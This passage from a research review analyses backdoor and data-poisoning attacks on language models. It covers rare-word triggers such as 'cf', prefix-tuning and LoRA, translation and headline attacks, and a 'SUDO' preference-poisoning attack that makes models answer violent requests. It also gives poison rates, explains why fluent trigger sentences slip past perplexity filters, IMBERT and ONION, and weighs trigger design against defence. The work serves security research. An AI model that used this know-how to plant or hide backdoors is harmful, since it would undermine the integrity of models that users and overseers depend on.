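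*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025), which proposes an improvement to the method, disputes that prefixes leave attention patterns unchanged. In its experiments on large language models, prefixes changed these patterns significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more, but the models still performed poorly. The paper argues that a prefix has little influence on a much longer input. If all attention scores were equal, 50 virtual tokens would receive 28% of the attention in a 128-token email but only 3% in a 1,659-token bill. However, with 50 virtual tokens, the Mars trigger worked almost perfectly on bills, so a long input doesn't rule out a backdoor.

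The theorem also doesn't predict the 2024 result in which the "cf" model produced the medical terms more often on clean bills than on triggered ones. A frozen model might detect "cf" and still be unable to connect it to the right response.

### More virtual tokens

If prefix-tuning fails because it trains too few parameters, adding virtual tokens should help. T5-small has 12 layers, which work with vectors of 512 numbers. If each virtual token adds one such vector per layer, 20 virtual tokens add about 123,000 trainable parameters (0.2% of the model's size) and 80 add about 492,000 (0.8%).

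Adding virtual tokens made the Mars trigger much more effective in the 2024 experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Besides the rise from 20% to nearly 100% on bills, Target Match on Wikipedia text rose from 20% to 80% as the number of virtual tokens increased from 20 to 80. Performance on clean inputs hardly changed for bills, news and Wikipedia text, and it improved for emails, where perplexity fell from above 28 to 25.

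With "cf", Target Match on bills stayed around 0 throughout. A shortage of parameters can't easily explain this, since four times as many should have helped at least a little. The result fits the theorem better, because a longer prefix lets a head add a wider variety of vectors but still can't raise the weight on "cf" relative to other tokens in the first layer.

Jiang and colleagues tested "cf" only with prefixes up to length 80, which leaves some doubt. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, found that performance on summarisation improved up to a prefix length of 200, while performance on turning tables into text peaked at 10. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues did try longer prefixes on clean data to choose a suitable length. The table compares the prefix-tuned models with fully fine-tuned ones. Higher ROUGE-1 and lower perplexity are better.

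| Dataset and measure | Full fine-tuning | Shortest prefix | 50 virtual tokens | Longest prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills, ROUGE-1 | 0.55 | 0.47 (30 tokens) | 0.50 | 0.50 (150 tokens) |
| News, ROUGE-1 | 0.33 | 0.18 (30 tokens) | 0.27 | 0.27 (100 tokens) |
| Wikipedia, perplexity | 25.7 | 25.4 (20 tokens) | 25.5 | 25.4 (80 tokens) |
| Emails, perplexity | 25.7 | 27.4 (20 tokens) | 26.6 | 26.6 (100 tokens) |

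On both summarisation datasets, prefix-tuning improved up to about 50 virtual tokens, but going to 150 didn't help, and it remained well below full fine-tuning. T5-small had trouble learning even the ordinary task through a prefix. The plateau makes it less likely that 200 virtual tokens would have made "cf" work on bills. On Wikipedia text, by contrast, 20 virtual tokens were enough to match full fine-tuning.

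A more revealing experiment would add the usual prefix to T5-small and freeze all of the original model except the embedding of "cf", which has only 512 numbers. If "cf" then worked on bills, the failure would be due to which parameters prefix-tuning trains, not how many. Kurita and colleagues' embedding surgery changed the same part of BERT, although they also trained the rest of the model afterward.

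### Evidence against a general limit

Other attacks show that a backdoor doesn't need many trainable parameters. Jiang and colleagues cite two 2022 attacks on classifiers, PPT by Wei Du and co-authors and BadPrompt by Xiangrui Cai and co-authors, as proof that parameter-efficient methods are vulnerable to data poisoning. Both target prompt-tuning, which learns virtual tokens at the model's input rather than at every layer. PPT is the attack in which a single "cf" worked well.

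Prompt-tuning is weaker than prefix-tuning. Petrov and colleagues point out that a prefix can reproduce the effect of any learned prompt, but the reverse isn't true. If "cf" can control a classifier through prompt-tuning, it can in principle control the same classifier through prefix-tuning. Frozen attention weights alone therefore can't make a rare word fail.

Short inputs may explain part of the difference. In an 11-word film review, an attention head that gives every token the same score already puts 8.3% of its weight on an added "cf". In a bill, full fine-tuning would have to raise the score of "cf" by 5 to give it the same weight. A classifier also outputs only one label, so a prefix may need to shift the output only slightly.

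The 2023 experiments with the Mars trigger provide more direct evidence because they compare both training methods on all four datasets. The table shows Target Match on triggered inputs when 5% of the training data is poisoned.

| Dataset | Trigger position | Prefix-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bills | random point | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Bills | three pieces | 0.83 | 0.84 |
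| News | start | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| News | random point | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| News | three pieces | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | start | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Wikipedia | random point | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Wikipedia | three pieces | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Emails | start | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Emails | random point | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Emails | three pieces | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Jiang and colleagues also tested poison rates of 1% and 10%, which makes 18 comparisons for each task. On summarisation, full fine-tuning was more vulnerable in 16, one was a tie, and prefix-tuning was more vulnerable in the remaining one by only 0.001. On completion, prefix-tuning was more vulnerable in 15, and in all three exceptions the trigger was at a random point.

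On summarisation, the gap between prefix-tuning and full fine-tuning was sometimes large, even with an ordinary sentence as the trigger. With the Mars sentence at the start of 1% of the news articles, the attack failed completely under prefix-tuning but had a Target Match of 0.9991 under full fine-tuning.

In the completion results, training more of the model didn't always make a backdoor easier to plant. Full fine-tuning did badly on Wikipedia text when the trigger was at the start, and a lack of triggered examples doesn't explain this. At a 5% poison rate, GPT-2 processed triggered texts about 9,300 times during training but rarely wrote the tumour passage when tested. With the trigger in the same position, T5-small reached a Target Match above 0.99 after processing triggered bills only about 3,800 times. The low learning rate may have suited T5-small better than GPT-2, in which case the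 reversal reflects the training settings more than the methods. The difficulty of starting the passage in the middle of a text may also have contributed.

Jiang and colleagues didn't test "cf" on completion with full fine-tuning, so the perfect score on bills doesn't guarantee that full fine-tuning would make "cf" work on Wikipedia text. Even the Mars trigger reached only 0.04 there, at the same position and with 5% of the data poisoned. Whether the attack works seems to depend on the combination of training method, task and trigger. On bills, "cf" was too weak for prefix-tuning, but either a longer trigger or full fine-tuning made the attack work.

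### Low-rank adaptation

Prefix-tuning is no longer the usual choice for training a small part of a large model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, as the standard way to customise one. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to it:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, it contains about a million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 16,384 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W contains. LoRA can therefore train as few numbers as prefix-tuning, but it changes the effect of the model's own matrices. If it modifies the matrices that produce queries and keys, it can change how much attention one input token gets relative to another, which a prefix can't do within a single layer.

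In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of BERT-large on six classification tasks, training each model five times. Their trigger was the string "[.*?]", which is about as unlikely in ordinary text as "cf". They added it to some of the training texts and changed those texts' labels to the target label.

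LoRA with a rank of 8 was more resistant to the backdoor than full fine-tuning on most tasks. Its performance under attack was up to 30% better on film reviews and on pairs of questions, and about equal on a test of grammatical acceptability. Both methods performed normally on inputs without the trigger. In tests of ranks from 4 to 512, higher ranks, which give the model more trainable parameters, made it less resistant.

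Liang and colleagues explain this with a theoretical model that treats the network as infinitely wide. A low rank restricts the directions in which training can change the model, which they argue leaves fewer ways to encode a trigger. The same restriction made LoRA more vulnerable to another kind of data poisoning, in which the attacker randomly changes labels without a trigger.

These results support the idea that training less of a model can weaken a backdoor, but the comparison changed the learning rate along with the rank. Low-rank LoRA used a learning rate of 0.00003, ten times the rate for full fine-tuning and high-rank LoRA. A lower learning rate would normally make a trigger harder to learn, so it probably doesn't explain why higher ranks were more vulnerable. The difference in learning rates still makes the size of the effect uncertain.

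LoRA's greater resistance to backdoors doesn't make it immune. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* reports that data poisoning can reliably plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, small files containing only the added matrices. It criticises the apparent assumption that a small number of parameters limits what an attacker can do. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) lists several attacks that use LoRA or QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory. One undoes a model's safety training when the trigger is present, and another scatters several trigger words across different parts of the input.

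None of these studies uses LoRA to repeat the "cf" experiment on bills. If LoRA made "cf" work with no more trainable parameters than a prefix of 50 virtual tokens, that would be strong evidence that the type of change matters more than the number of parameters. If "cf" failed again, the small number of parameters would be a more likely cause.

Training only a small part of a model can also preserve a backdoor that is already there. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) examines how well backdoors survive fine-tuning. In a BERT film-review classifier with a rare-token trigger, the attack success rate was still 99.70% after fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, but 7.48% with the paper's modified version. For a LLaMA model on the same task, the paper gives a combined score of −5.62 for LoRA and 56.95 for full fine-tuning. The score appears to be clean accuracy minus attack success rate. If so, the attack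 worked at most 43% of the time after full fine-tuning, while after LoRA its success rate was higher than the model's accuracy on clean reviews. Users who train only a small part of a model may therefore be better protected against poisoned fine-tuning data but more exposed to a backdoor already in the model they downloaded.

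## The case that rare words do work on generation

A well-documented success in machine translation refutes Jiang and colleagues' broadest claim, that rare-word triggers are ineffective in text generation. In other studies, attackers have used rare tokens, or strings that contain them, to control news headlines, descriptions of computer code and chatbot answers. These successes count against the failure on bills only to the extent that the attacks resemble the one that failed, and many don't resemble it closely. Their triggers range from single rare words to ordinary phrases and whole lines of code. Some attackers want one fixed output, while others want a general behaviour, for which the test of success is looser.

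### Single rare words in translation

Sun and colleagues took the five trigger words that Kurita and colleagues had used on classifiers, including "cf", and inserted one at a random position in each poisoned English sentence. They replaced each poisoned sentence's German translation with the same four-token malicious output. They always trained on all the clean sentence pairs and varied the number of poisoned pairs they added. The table shows results for a smaller dataset (IWSLT, with 153,000 clean pairs) and a larger one (WMT, with 3.9 million). The triggered columns give BLEU against the malicious output, and the clean columns give BLEU against correct translations.

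| Poisoned pairs per 100 clean pairs | IWSLT, triggered | IWSLT, clean | WMT, triggered | WMT, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.78 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 1 | 90.19 | 28.74 | 97.1 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 98.76 | 28.55 | 99.2 | 27.0 |
| 10 | 99.12 | 28.49 | 99.5 | 27.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 28.31 | 99.9 | 27.0 |

One poisoned pair for every hundred clean ones was enough to make the trigger work nearly every time. Its success rate was higher than the score of 90 suggests, because an ordinary translation is about five times as long as the malicious output and adds many unmatched tokens to the total. If every output was either the exact malicious text or an ordinary translation of about 20 tokens, a score of 90 means the trigger worked on about 99 sentences in 100.

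A high poison rate can't explain this success. The benchmark contains as many poisoned pairs as clean ones, but the attack needed only a small fraction of them. On the smaller dataset, a rate of one per hundred is about 1,500 poisoned pairs, fewer than the nearly 1,900 poisoned bills used when "cf" failed under prefix-tuning.

The rare-word attack was also the best of the four Sun and colleagues compared. Of the others, one used an unusual sentence structure, one used learned synonym substitutions, and one used poisoned sentences with no visible trigger. The rare-word attack beat them by 2 to 6 BLEU points at the lowest poison rate and stayed ahead at every higher rate on both datasets. If rare words were generally poor triggers for generation, this attack should have come last.

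These scores come from the longer online version of the paper. The version Sun and colleagues published at AAAI-23, a large AI conference, describes the rare-word attack but omits its rows from the results table. This hardly weakens the evidence, because the rows for the other attacks are the same in both versions.

In dialogue, the same trigger words scored only 4.13 BLEU, but the targets were varied abusive replies, and BLEU is a poor measure of success there. One of the study's defences finds the trigger word and alters the input, and it cut the score to 0.40. The rare word therefore did push the replies towards the abusive ones, though neither score measures how often it succeeded.

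Translation is an easier setting than summarising bills in at least three ways. The inputs are single sentences, the target is four tokens long, and Sun and colleagues trained the whole network, apparently without pre-training. The result refutes the claim that rare words always fail on generation, but it is consistent with "cf" failing in front of a long document when most of the model is frozen.

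### Summaries and headlines

Summarisation is a closer comparison. In *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models*, Chen, Cheng and Huang (2023) attacked models that, like T5, turn one text into another. By altering 0.2% of the training data, they made the models write a chosen keyword or sentence, and report success rates above 90% in translation and summarisation on several datasets and models. The lowest poison rate in Jiang and colleagues' experiments was five times as high.

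Chen and colleagues also used byte pair encoding, which splits words into smaller pieces, to create several new triggers, so that a defender can't look for one fixed string. Their work is strong evidence that summarisation isn't generally hard to attack, but weaker evidence that a single "cf" is enough. The overall figure covers different triggers and targets, and a model can fit a keyword into an otherwise normal summary more easily than it can switch to a paragraph about tumours.

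Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, studied a different threat, in which the attacker takes part in the training. In federated learning, many clients each train a copy of a shared model on their own data, and a server averages their changes. The attacker controls a few clients. The shared model was BART, an encoder-decoder like T5, trained to write headlines for short news texts. The attacker wanted the model to produce the headline "Court Orders Obama To Pay $400 Million In Restitution" for every input containing the trigger.

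The triggers were the tokens "RH", "UI" and "GF", which Yoo and Kwak chose because they were among the rarest two-letter tokens in a general collection of text. They inserted all three among the first ten words of each poisoned text. Whenever the server selected one of the attacker's clients, that client first trained normally on ordinary headlines. It then ran a second phase that changed only the embeddings of the trigger tokens. If w stands for those embeddings and L for the error on triggered inputs, each step of this phase is

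w ← w − (learning rate) × ∇L(w)

and every other weight stays as it is. Honest clients hardly ever encounter the three tokens, so their training barely touches the embeddings. When the server averages the changes, it shrinks the attacker's contribution but doesn't reverse it.

When the attacker controlled 3% of the clients, the model wrote the exact target headline for 63% of triggered inputs, and the average ROUGE score against the target was 0.81. At 5%, the figures were 85% and 0.98. The outputs that didn't match exactly were often close. At 5%, their ROUGE scores must have averaged about 0.87 for the overall average to reach 0.98. On bills, by contrast, the model seems to have written either the whole tumour passage or none of it.

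The main result bears on two of the explanations for the failure of "cf". In the backdoor phase, the attacker never trains the decoder to remember the target, so three embeddings have to make the model generate a nine-word sentence. Rare tokens can evidently trigger an output of several words. The attack also changes only about 2,300 numbers in the smaller version of BART and 3,100 in the larger, whereas Jiang and colleagues' shortest prefix for T5-small had about 123,000. That supports the view that the problem with prefix-tuning is that it leaves the trigger's embedding frozen, not that it trains too few parameters.

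Yoo and Kwak point out that headlines needed more attacking clients than classification, where 1% was enough for sorting news posts by topic and 0.5% or less for film reviews. Most of this difference may come from shorter training, since the headline model trained for only 20 rounds, compared with 50 for the news posts and 100 for the reviews. If the server picks ten clients per round, an attacker with 1% of the clients gets about five turns in 50 rounds, and an attacker with 3% gets about six turns in 20 rounds. Generation may still be somewhat harder to attack, as five turns gave success rates of 87% to 99% on the classification tasks in the main experiments, while about six turns gave an exact headline in 63% of cases. However, exact match is a stricter test than choosing one label, and the attacks used different numbers of trigger words.

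### Rare tokens inside a longer trigger

Wang and colleagues, whose models describe Java functions in plain English, used a line of "dead code" as their basic trigger. The line tells the computer to print "Error" if 1 is less than 0, so it never has any effect. They also tested a version with a few random variations and one in which another language model wrote a new comment for each function. Each trigger is roughly one line, or about 20 tokens. Since the models accept at most 320 tokens, the trigger makes up at least 6% of the input, a larger share than any of the Mars triggers in the 2024 experiments.

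The attacks needed few poisoned examples. In a training set of 10,000 functions, success rates were zero with one poisoned example (a poison rate of 0.01%). With ten (0.1%), they were above 80% for every combination of model and trigger except one, which reached 9.4%. Beyond a poison rate of 0.5%, they were all above 95%. Nearly all of the rise came between three and nine poisoned examples. Jiang and colleagues found a similarly steep rise with the Mars trigger on news, but at higher poison rates, between 1% and 5%.

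To test whether rare tokens make better triggers, Wang and colleagues kept the line of dead code and replaced the word it prints. They tried 96 six-letter tokens, each found in between 0.1% and 1% of the training functions, and trained a separate model for each. Rarer tokens gave higher success rates, but the relationship was weak. The correlations between token frequency and success rate were −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. Squaring these shows that rarity is associated with about 5%, 1% and 16% of the variation in success rate. The CodeT5+ correlation could easily be chance, because nearly all attacks on that model succeeded anyway.

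They also tried six Greek letters and emojis that never occurred in the training set. In 17 of 18 experiments, these did better than the average of the other tokens, and they almost never set off the backdoor by accident. If rare words were generally weak triggers, these tokens should have done worse. But the rare token always sat inside an unusual line, so the model could also use the rest of the line to detect the trigger. The experiments therefore show that rarity helps a longer trigger, but they don't show that a rare word is enough on its own.

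The same study supports Jiang and colleagues on length. Wang and colleagues added between one and ten about equally common tokens to the line, then compared the shorter half of the triggers with the longer half. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the average success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% for the shorter triggers and 29.6% for the longer ones. Triggers of neighbouring lengths did not differ significantly. Since every trigger succeeds once the poison rate passes 0.5%, length seems to matter mainly when the model has barely enough poisoned examples to learn from. Yoo and Kwak observed something similar on classifiers, where extra trigger words helped in federated learning even when ordinary training had already reached 100% success.

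The same trigger could succeed or fail depending on the training settings. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the average success rate was above 80% when training updated the model's weights after every example, but below 5% when it updated them after every 32. More training could also lower the success rate. With five poisoned examples, the attack on CodeT5+ succeeded more than 90% of the time after four passes through the data, but only about 25% after ten. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to memorise whole poisoned functions instead of the trigger. At a poison rate of 5%, success was above 99% after the first pass, so this kind of overfitting probably does not explain the failure on bills.

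The number of poisoned examples also mattered, not just the poison rate. At a rate of 0.01%, the attack never worked with 10,000 training functions but worked with 200,000, because the same rate then gave 20 poisoned examples instead of one. Souly and co-authors argued in 2025 that attacking language models in general takes a nearly constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set.

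According to the abstract of the code study, 20 poisoned examples among 454,451 successfully plant a backdoor, but the success rates at that size ranged from 0% to 14.1%. With 300,000 functions or fewer, the fixed line of dead code had success rates above 60% on CodeT5+ and above 70% on CodeT5. It failed entirely on PLBART. These results don't help explain why "cf" failed on bills, where the model had many times more poisoned examples.

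### When the target is a behaviour

In all the successful attacks so far, the attacker wanted the model to output particular words. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) describes earlier attacks on translation and summarisation models as usually forcing a predetermined sequence into the output. Attacks on chatbots often aim to produce a behaviour instead, such as complying with harmful requests.

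Rando and Tramèr tried this in 2024 with the trigger "SUDO". They attacked training from human feedback, in which people compare two answers to a request and the model learns to prefer the answer they chose. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, used "SUDO" as a baseline for a new attack of their own. They added a trigger to the end of violent requests in the training data and swapped the labels, so that the harmful answer became the preferred one. Their main experiments used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers by minimising

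−log σ( β · log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

Here x is the request, y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ is the rejected one. The model π starts from an earlier version π₀, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, so swapping the two trains the model to favor harmful answers after the trigger.

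"SUDO" differs somewhat from "cf" as a trigger because it is the name of a well-known computer command and, in capital letters, stands out from ordinary text. Dutta and colleagues classify it as a rare token and compare it with natural sentences that express anger. The table shows the percentage of violent requests that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.1. The natural trigger here is a single angry phrase picked at random. In the last two columns, the test requests contain angry phrases that were not in either model's training data.

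| Model | Poison rate | Trained on "SUDO", tested on "SUDO" | Trained on a phrase, tested on that phrase | Trained on "SUDO", tested on new phrases | Trained on a phrase, tested on new phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 1% | 45.0 | 38.4 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 10% | 81.2 | 81.4 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 1% | 67.5 | 70.0 | 38.8 | 44.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 10% | 68.0 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 50.3 |
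| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 71.0 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 87.4 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 53.3 |

When models were tested on the trigger they were trained with, "SUDO" did better than the natural phrase in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three, and no gap exceeded 8 points. The rare token therefore worked about as well as the natural phrase, in sharp contrast to the results on bills.

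On new angry phrases, "SUDO" did as well as the random phrase or slightly worse. The gap became very large when Dutta and colleagues trained models on 2,000 phrases chosen to cover many ways of expressing anger. At a 10% poison rate, these models gave harmful answers to new phrases 76% to 86% of the time. On angry phrases about subjects outside the training data, they did so 78% to 87% of the time, compared with 32% to 49% for the models trained on "SUDO".

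In these recent results, a rare token does worse than natural language, but the results have little to do with whether a model can learn the token. The test requests contained an angry phrase but not "SUDO". An attacker who wants a secret trigger would prefer the model to ignore such requests, so a low score suggests that the trigger is precise. The score is a failure only if the attacker wants the backdoor to respond to angry users in general.

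The same columns show that the success rates for "SUDO" overstate its effect. After training on "SUDO" at a 10% poison rate, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 87.4% of requests with the trigger, but also to 51.2% of requests with an unfamiliar angry phrase in its place. The trigger therefore accounts for about 36 percentage points. Across the six rows, this difference ranges from 20 to 49 points. The models trained on "SUDO" also gave harmful answers to 12% to 28% of normal inputs. The fixed tumour passage is a much clearer test of whether the trigger caused the output, because clean models practically never produce it.

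Another recent attack uses an ordinary phrase to trigger a behaviour that is easy to check. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often suggested a wrong answer, which the models learned to ignore. When the question began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", they learned to agree with the suggestion instead. The phrase appeared in about 250 training examples (12.5%). Other examples included part of the trigger but kept the correct answer, so the models could not simply react to any odd opening.

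Ordinary backdoors of this kind worked on close to 100% of the 96 triggered test questions, while accuracy on normal questions stayed at about 88%. Khilar trained all the layers but froze the embeddings, the reverse of what Yoo and Kwak did in their backdoor phase. An attacker can evidently backdoor a generating model without changing the trigger's embedding, if the layers above it can adapt. Prefix-tuning freezes both the embeddings and those layers. The trigger phrase is only loosely comparable to "cf", because it has several tokens, the questions are short, and the correct and incorrect answers may differ only in the name of a city.

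### How the designs differ from the failed attack

The table brings the attacks together. "Training" refers to the parts of the model that the poisoned examples changed, or to the training method.

| Study | Task | Model | Trigger | Poison rate | Training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | translation | Transformer-base | one rare word | about 1% | whole network | BLEU of 90 to 97 against a fixed output |
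| Sun and colleagues | dialogue | Transformer-base | rare words | about 33% | whole network | BLEU of 4 against varied abusive replies |
| Chen and colleagues | translation, summarisation | several encoder-decoder models | several, some made with byte pair encoding | 0.2% | on poisoned data | above 90% for a keyword or sentence |
| Yoo and Kwak | headlines | BART | three rare tokens | 3% to 5% of clients | three embeddings | exact match of 63% to 85% |
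| Wang and colleagues | describing code | CodeT5, CodeT5+, PLBART | a line of code or a comment | 0.1% | fine-tuning | exact match above 80% in most tests |
| Dutta and colleagues | answering violent requests | 1.3 to 8 billion weights | "SUDO" | 1% to 10% | fine-tuning and preference training | 45% to 87% judged harmful |
| Khilar | answering questions | SmolLM2-360M, GPT-2-medium | a two-word phrase | 12.5% | all layers except embeddings | close to 100% agreement with wrong answers |

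Only the attacks on translation and headlines clearly use bare rare words to produce a fixed output, as Jiang and colleagues tried to do. Their inputs are much shorter than the bills. Three trigger tokens equal a tenth of the length of a 30-word news text, while one "cf" was 0.06% of a bill. Both attacks also change parts of the model that prefix-tuning freezes. Because they differ from Jiang and colleagues' attack in both input length and training method, we can't tell from their success alone which difference mattered.

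Jiang and colleagues' experiment with full fine-tuning helps to separate the effects of input length and freezing the model. In that experiment, "cf" produced the tumour passage perfectly in front of the same long bills. A single rare word has therefore worked on both short and long inputs when the whole network was trained, but not on long inputs when the model was frozen. These experiments don't include a short input with a frozen model. The closest is Jiang and colleagues' email experiment, with inputs of about 100 tokens, where "cf" still did worse than three ordinary words.

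A researcher could fill this gap by repeating the translation attack with prefix-tuning on a pre-trained model, using the same sentences, trigger words and four-token target. If the rare word still worked, freezing the model would not be enough to stop the attack, and the long input or long target would have to be part of the cause of failure on other generation tasks. If the rare word failed, the training method would be the most likely cause, even for short texts.

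### Model size

The translation results make it unlikely that small model size is a general explanation for failures like that of "cf" on T5-small, which has about 60 million weights. Transformer-base is roughly the same size, and it learned a single rare-word trigger almost perfectly from one poisoned pair per hundred. Khilar's models, with a few hundred million weights, learned a two-word trigger and distinguished it from similar phrases.

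The effect of "SUDO" shows no steady trend with model size. At a 1% poison rate, harmful answers to requests with the trigger rose from 45% in the model with 1.3 billion weights to 71% in the one with 8 billion, but the larger model also gave more harmful answers to angry requests without it. At that poison rate, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 percentage points in the smallest of the three models, 29 in the middle one and 23 in the largest. At a 10% poison rate, the increases were 49, 20 and 36 points. The three models also belong to different families and had different training before the attack, so even a clear trend would be hard to attribute to size.

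Dutta and colleagues also tested "SUDO" with proximal policy optimisation, an older method that first trains a separate model to score answers. The trigger's effect, calculated the same way, was 19 to 24 points in models with 2 and 3 billion weights. A larger model might still be better at learning a rare word through a prefix, since it could represent the word more distinctly before fine-tuning starts. These attacks don't test that possibility, because they vary the model's size without freezing it.

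## What the findings mean for trigger design and for defence

An attacker who can't rely on a single rare word such as "cf" has to use a longer or more distinctive trigger, which usually gives a defender more to find. How much more depends on why the rare word failed.

If "cf" fails because it is too small a part of a long input, the attacker has to add trigger text as documents get longer. The trigger that worked on bills repeats "cf" about 55 times, and anyone who opens a poisoned bill will notice it. Three sentences about Mars are easier to overlook, although a careful reader would probably still spot them at the start of a bill. Jiang and colleagues proposed random placement partly because simple checks can catch a trigger in a fixed position. In their 2024 experiments on bills, however, random placement led to the worst summaries of clean bills and the most accidental medical passages,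 so it made the backdoor easier to detect in the finished model, even though it hid the trigger in the training data.

If rare-word triggers fail because prefix-tuning trains too little of the model, the attacker needs the more noticeable trigger. Jiang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the victim will fine-tune the model, so the trigger has to work whether the victim trains all the weights or only a prefix.

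The length of the output mainly affects the choice of target. A fixed passage is easy for the model to learn, but a defender who searched the training data for duplicate summaries would find every copy of the tumour passage without knowing anything about the trigger, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this. A correct summary with its numbers changed leaves no duplicates, and a reader is less likely to notice the error, but the trigger has to influence several points in the output.

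### Filtering out unusual training examples

Jiang and colleagues tested one defence that cleans the training data. It computes the perplexity of every training example with a 5-gram language model, which predicts each word from the four before it, and discards the 10% of examples with the highest perplexity. The table shows the share of poisoned examples it removed at poison rates from 1% to 10%.

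| Dataset | Mars sentence | Repeated "cf" |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 9–10% | 60–70% |
| News | 7–9% | 20–21% |
| Wikipedia | 4–8% | 5–8% |
| Emails | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Discarding 10% of the examples at random would remove about 10% of the poisoned ones. The filter therefore did no better than chance against the Mars sentences on any dataset. Repeated "cf" was much easier to find in bills and somewhat easier in news, but no easier in Wikipedia text or emails.

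Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the attacks still worked after filtering, but the remaining poison rate can be estimated. With 5% of the bills poisoned, the filter would cut the rate to about 2% for repeated "cf" and leave it at 5% for the Mars sentences. On emails, it would discard almost only clean examples, raising the rate from 5% to about 5.6%.

The Mars sentences get past the filter because they are fluent. A model that uses only four words of context can't detect that a sentence about a planet doesn't belong in a bill. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a more powerful language model might filter better, but it would need more computation.

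The effect of "cf" depends on its share of the text. If k trigger tokens each have a loss higher by d than the average of the n ordinary tokens, then

new perplexity = old perplexity × e^(k·d / (n + k))

If each "cf" is 1,000 times less probable than a typical token (d is about 6.9), a run of 55 copies raises the perplexity of an average bill by about 25%, while a single "cf" raises it by only 0.4%. A single "cf" raises the perplexity of an 11-word film review by 78%. This filter can therefore find the longer trigger that worked on bills, but the single "cf" that failed on them would be almost undetectable. The researchers didn't run the filter on a single "cf".

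This calculation doesn't explain the differences between datasets, because repeated "cf" makes up a similar share of the input in all four. A more likely reason is that bills share a formulaic style. If their perplexities are close together, a 25% increase puts most poisoned bills in the top tenth. Emails vary much more, so the same increase could easily go unnoticed.

### Removing suspicious words

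Another defence, IMBERT, works while the model is in use. It ranks the tokens in each input by how much attention they receive and deletes the top K. Its designers made it for classifiers like BERT, so Jiang and colleagues adapted it to T5-small and GPT-2. They set K to the exact number of trigger tokens, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Even with this advantage, IMBERT found at most 13% of the trigger tokens in news, Wikipedia text and emails. On bills, it found up to 39% of the Mars tokens but no more than 11% of the "cf" tokens. Since the triggers make up 3% to 4% of the input, deleting the same number of tokens at random would remove 3% to 4% of them. IMBERT was better than chance in most cases but worse on "cf" in news, where it found only 1% to 2% of the trigger tokens. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often the backdoor still worked after the deletions.

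They also considered ONION, which deletes each word in turn and checks how far the perplexity drops. A large drop suggests that the word doesn't belong, and ONION removes it. They didn't run it because it would take too much computing on long inputs and, since it checks one word at a time, would probably miss triggers made of several words.

The first reason holds for bills but not for every dataset. ONION scores n shortened versions of an n-word text, so the work grows with n². This means scoring about 120 words for an 11-word review, about 2.75 million for an average bill, and about 52 billion for the whole training set of bills. All the training emails would require only about 62 million. Defenders can also apply ONION only to the inputs that users submit, which is far less work than cleaning a training set.

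Later experiments support the second reason. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) planted backdoors in instruction-following models, using either a single "cf" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie" as the trigger. They poisoned 20% of the training data to make the trigger produce either an insulting answer or a refusal. The table gives attack success rates on 218 test instructions, judged by GPT-4o.

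| Model and target | "cf", no defence | "cf", ONION | Sentence, no defence | Sentence, ONION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, insults | 83.5% | 29.4% | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama2-7B, refusals | 87.6% | 45.0% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, insults | 48.6% | 33.5% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, refusals | 42.2% | 60.6% | 85.8% | 93.6% |

ONION weakened the "cf" backdoor in three of four cases but did little against the Mars sentence. In the fourth "cf" case, refusals became more common, perhaps because ONION also deleted words the model needed to understand the instruction. Jiang and colleagues were therefore probably right that ONION would fail against Mars sentences, but their argument doesn't apply to a single "cf". Sun and colleagues likewise found that ONION detected 94% to 97% of inserted rare words in translation and dialogue.

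Kim and Lee's attention measurements suggest another weakness of defences like IMBERT. With refusals as the target, the average attention weight on "cf" was 0.37 in the poisoned Llama2-7B and 0.48 in the poisoned Qwen3-8B, yet the backdoor worked twice as often in Llama2-7B. A model can attend strongly to a trigger without reliably producing the attacker's output.

### Triggers with an ordinary meaning

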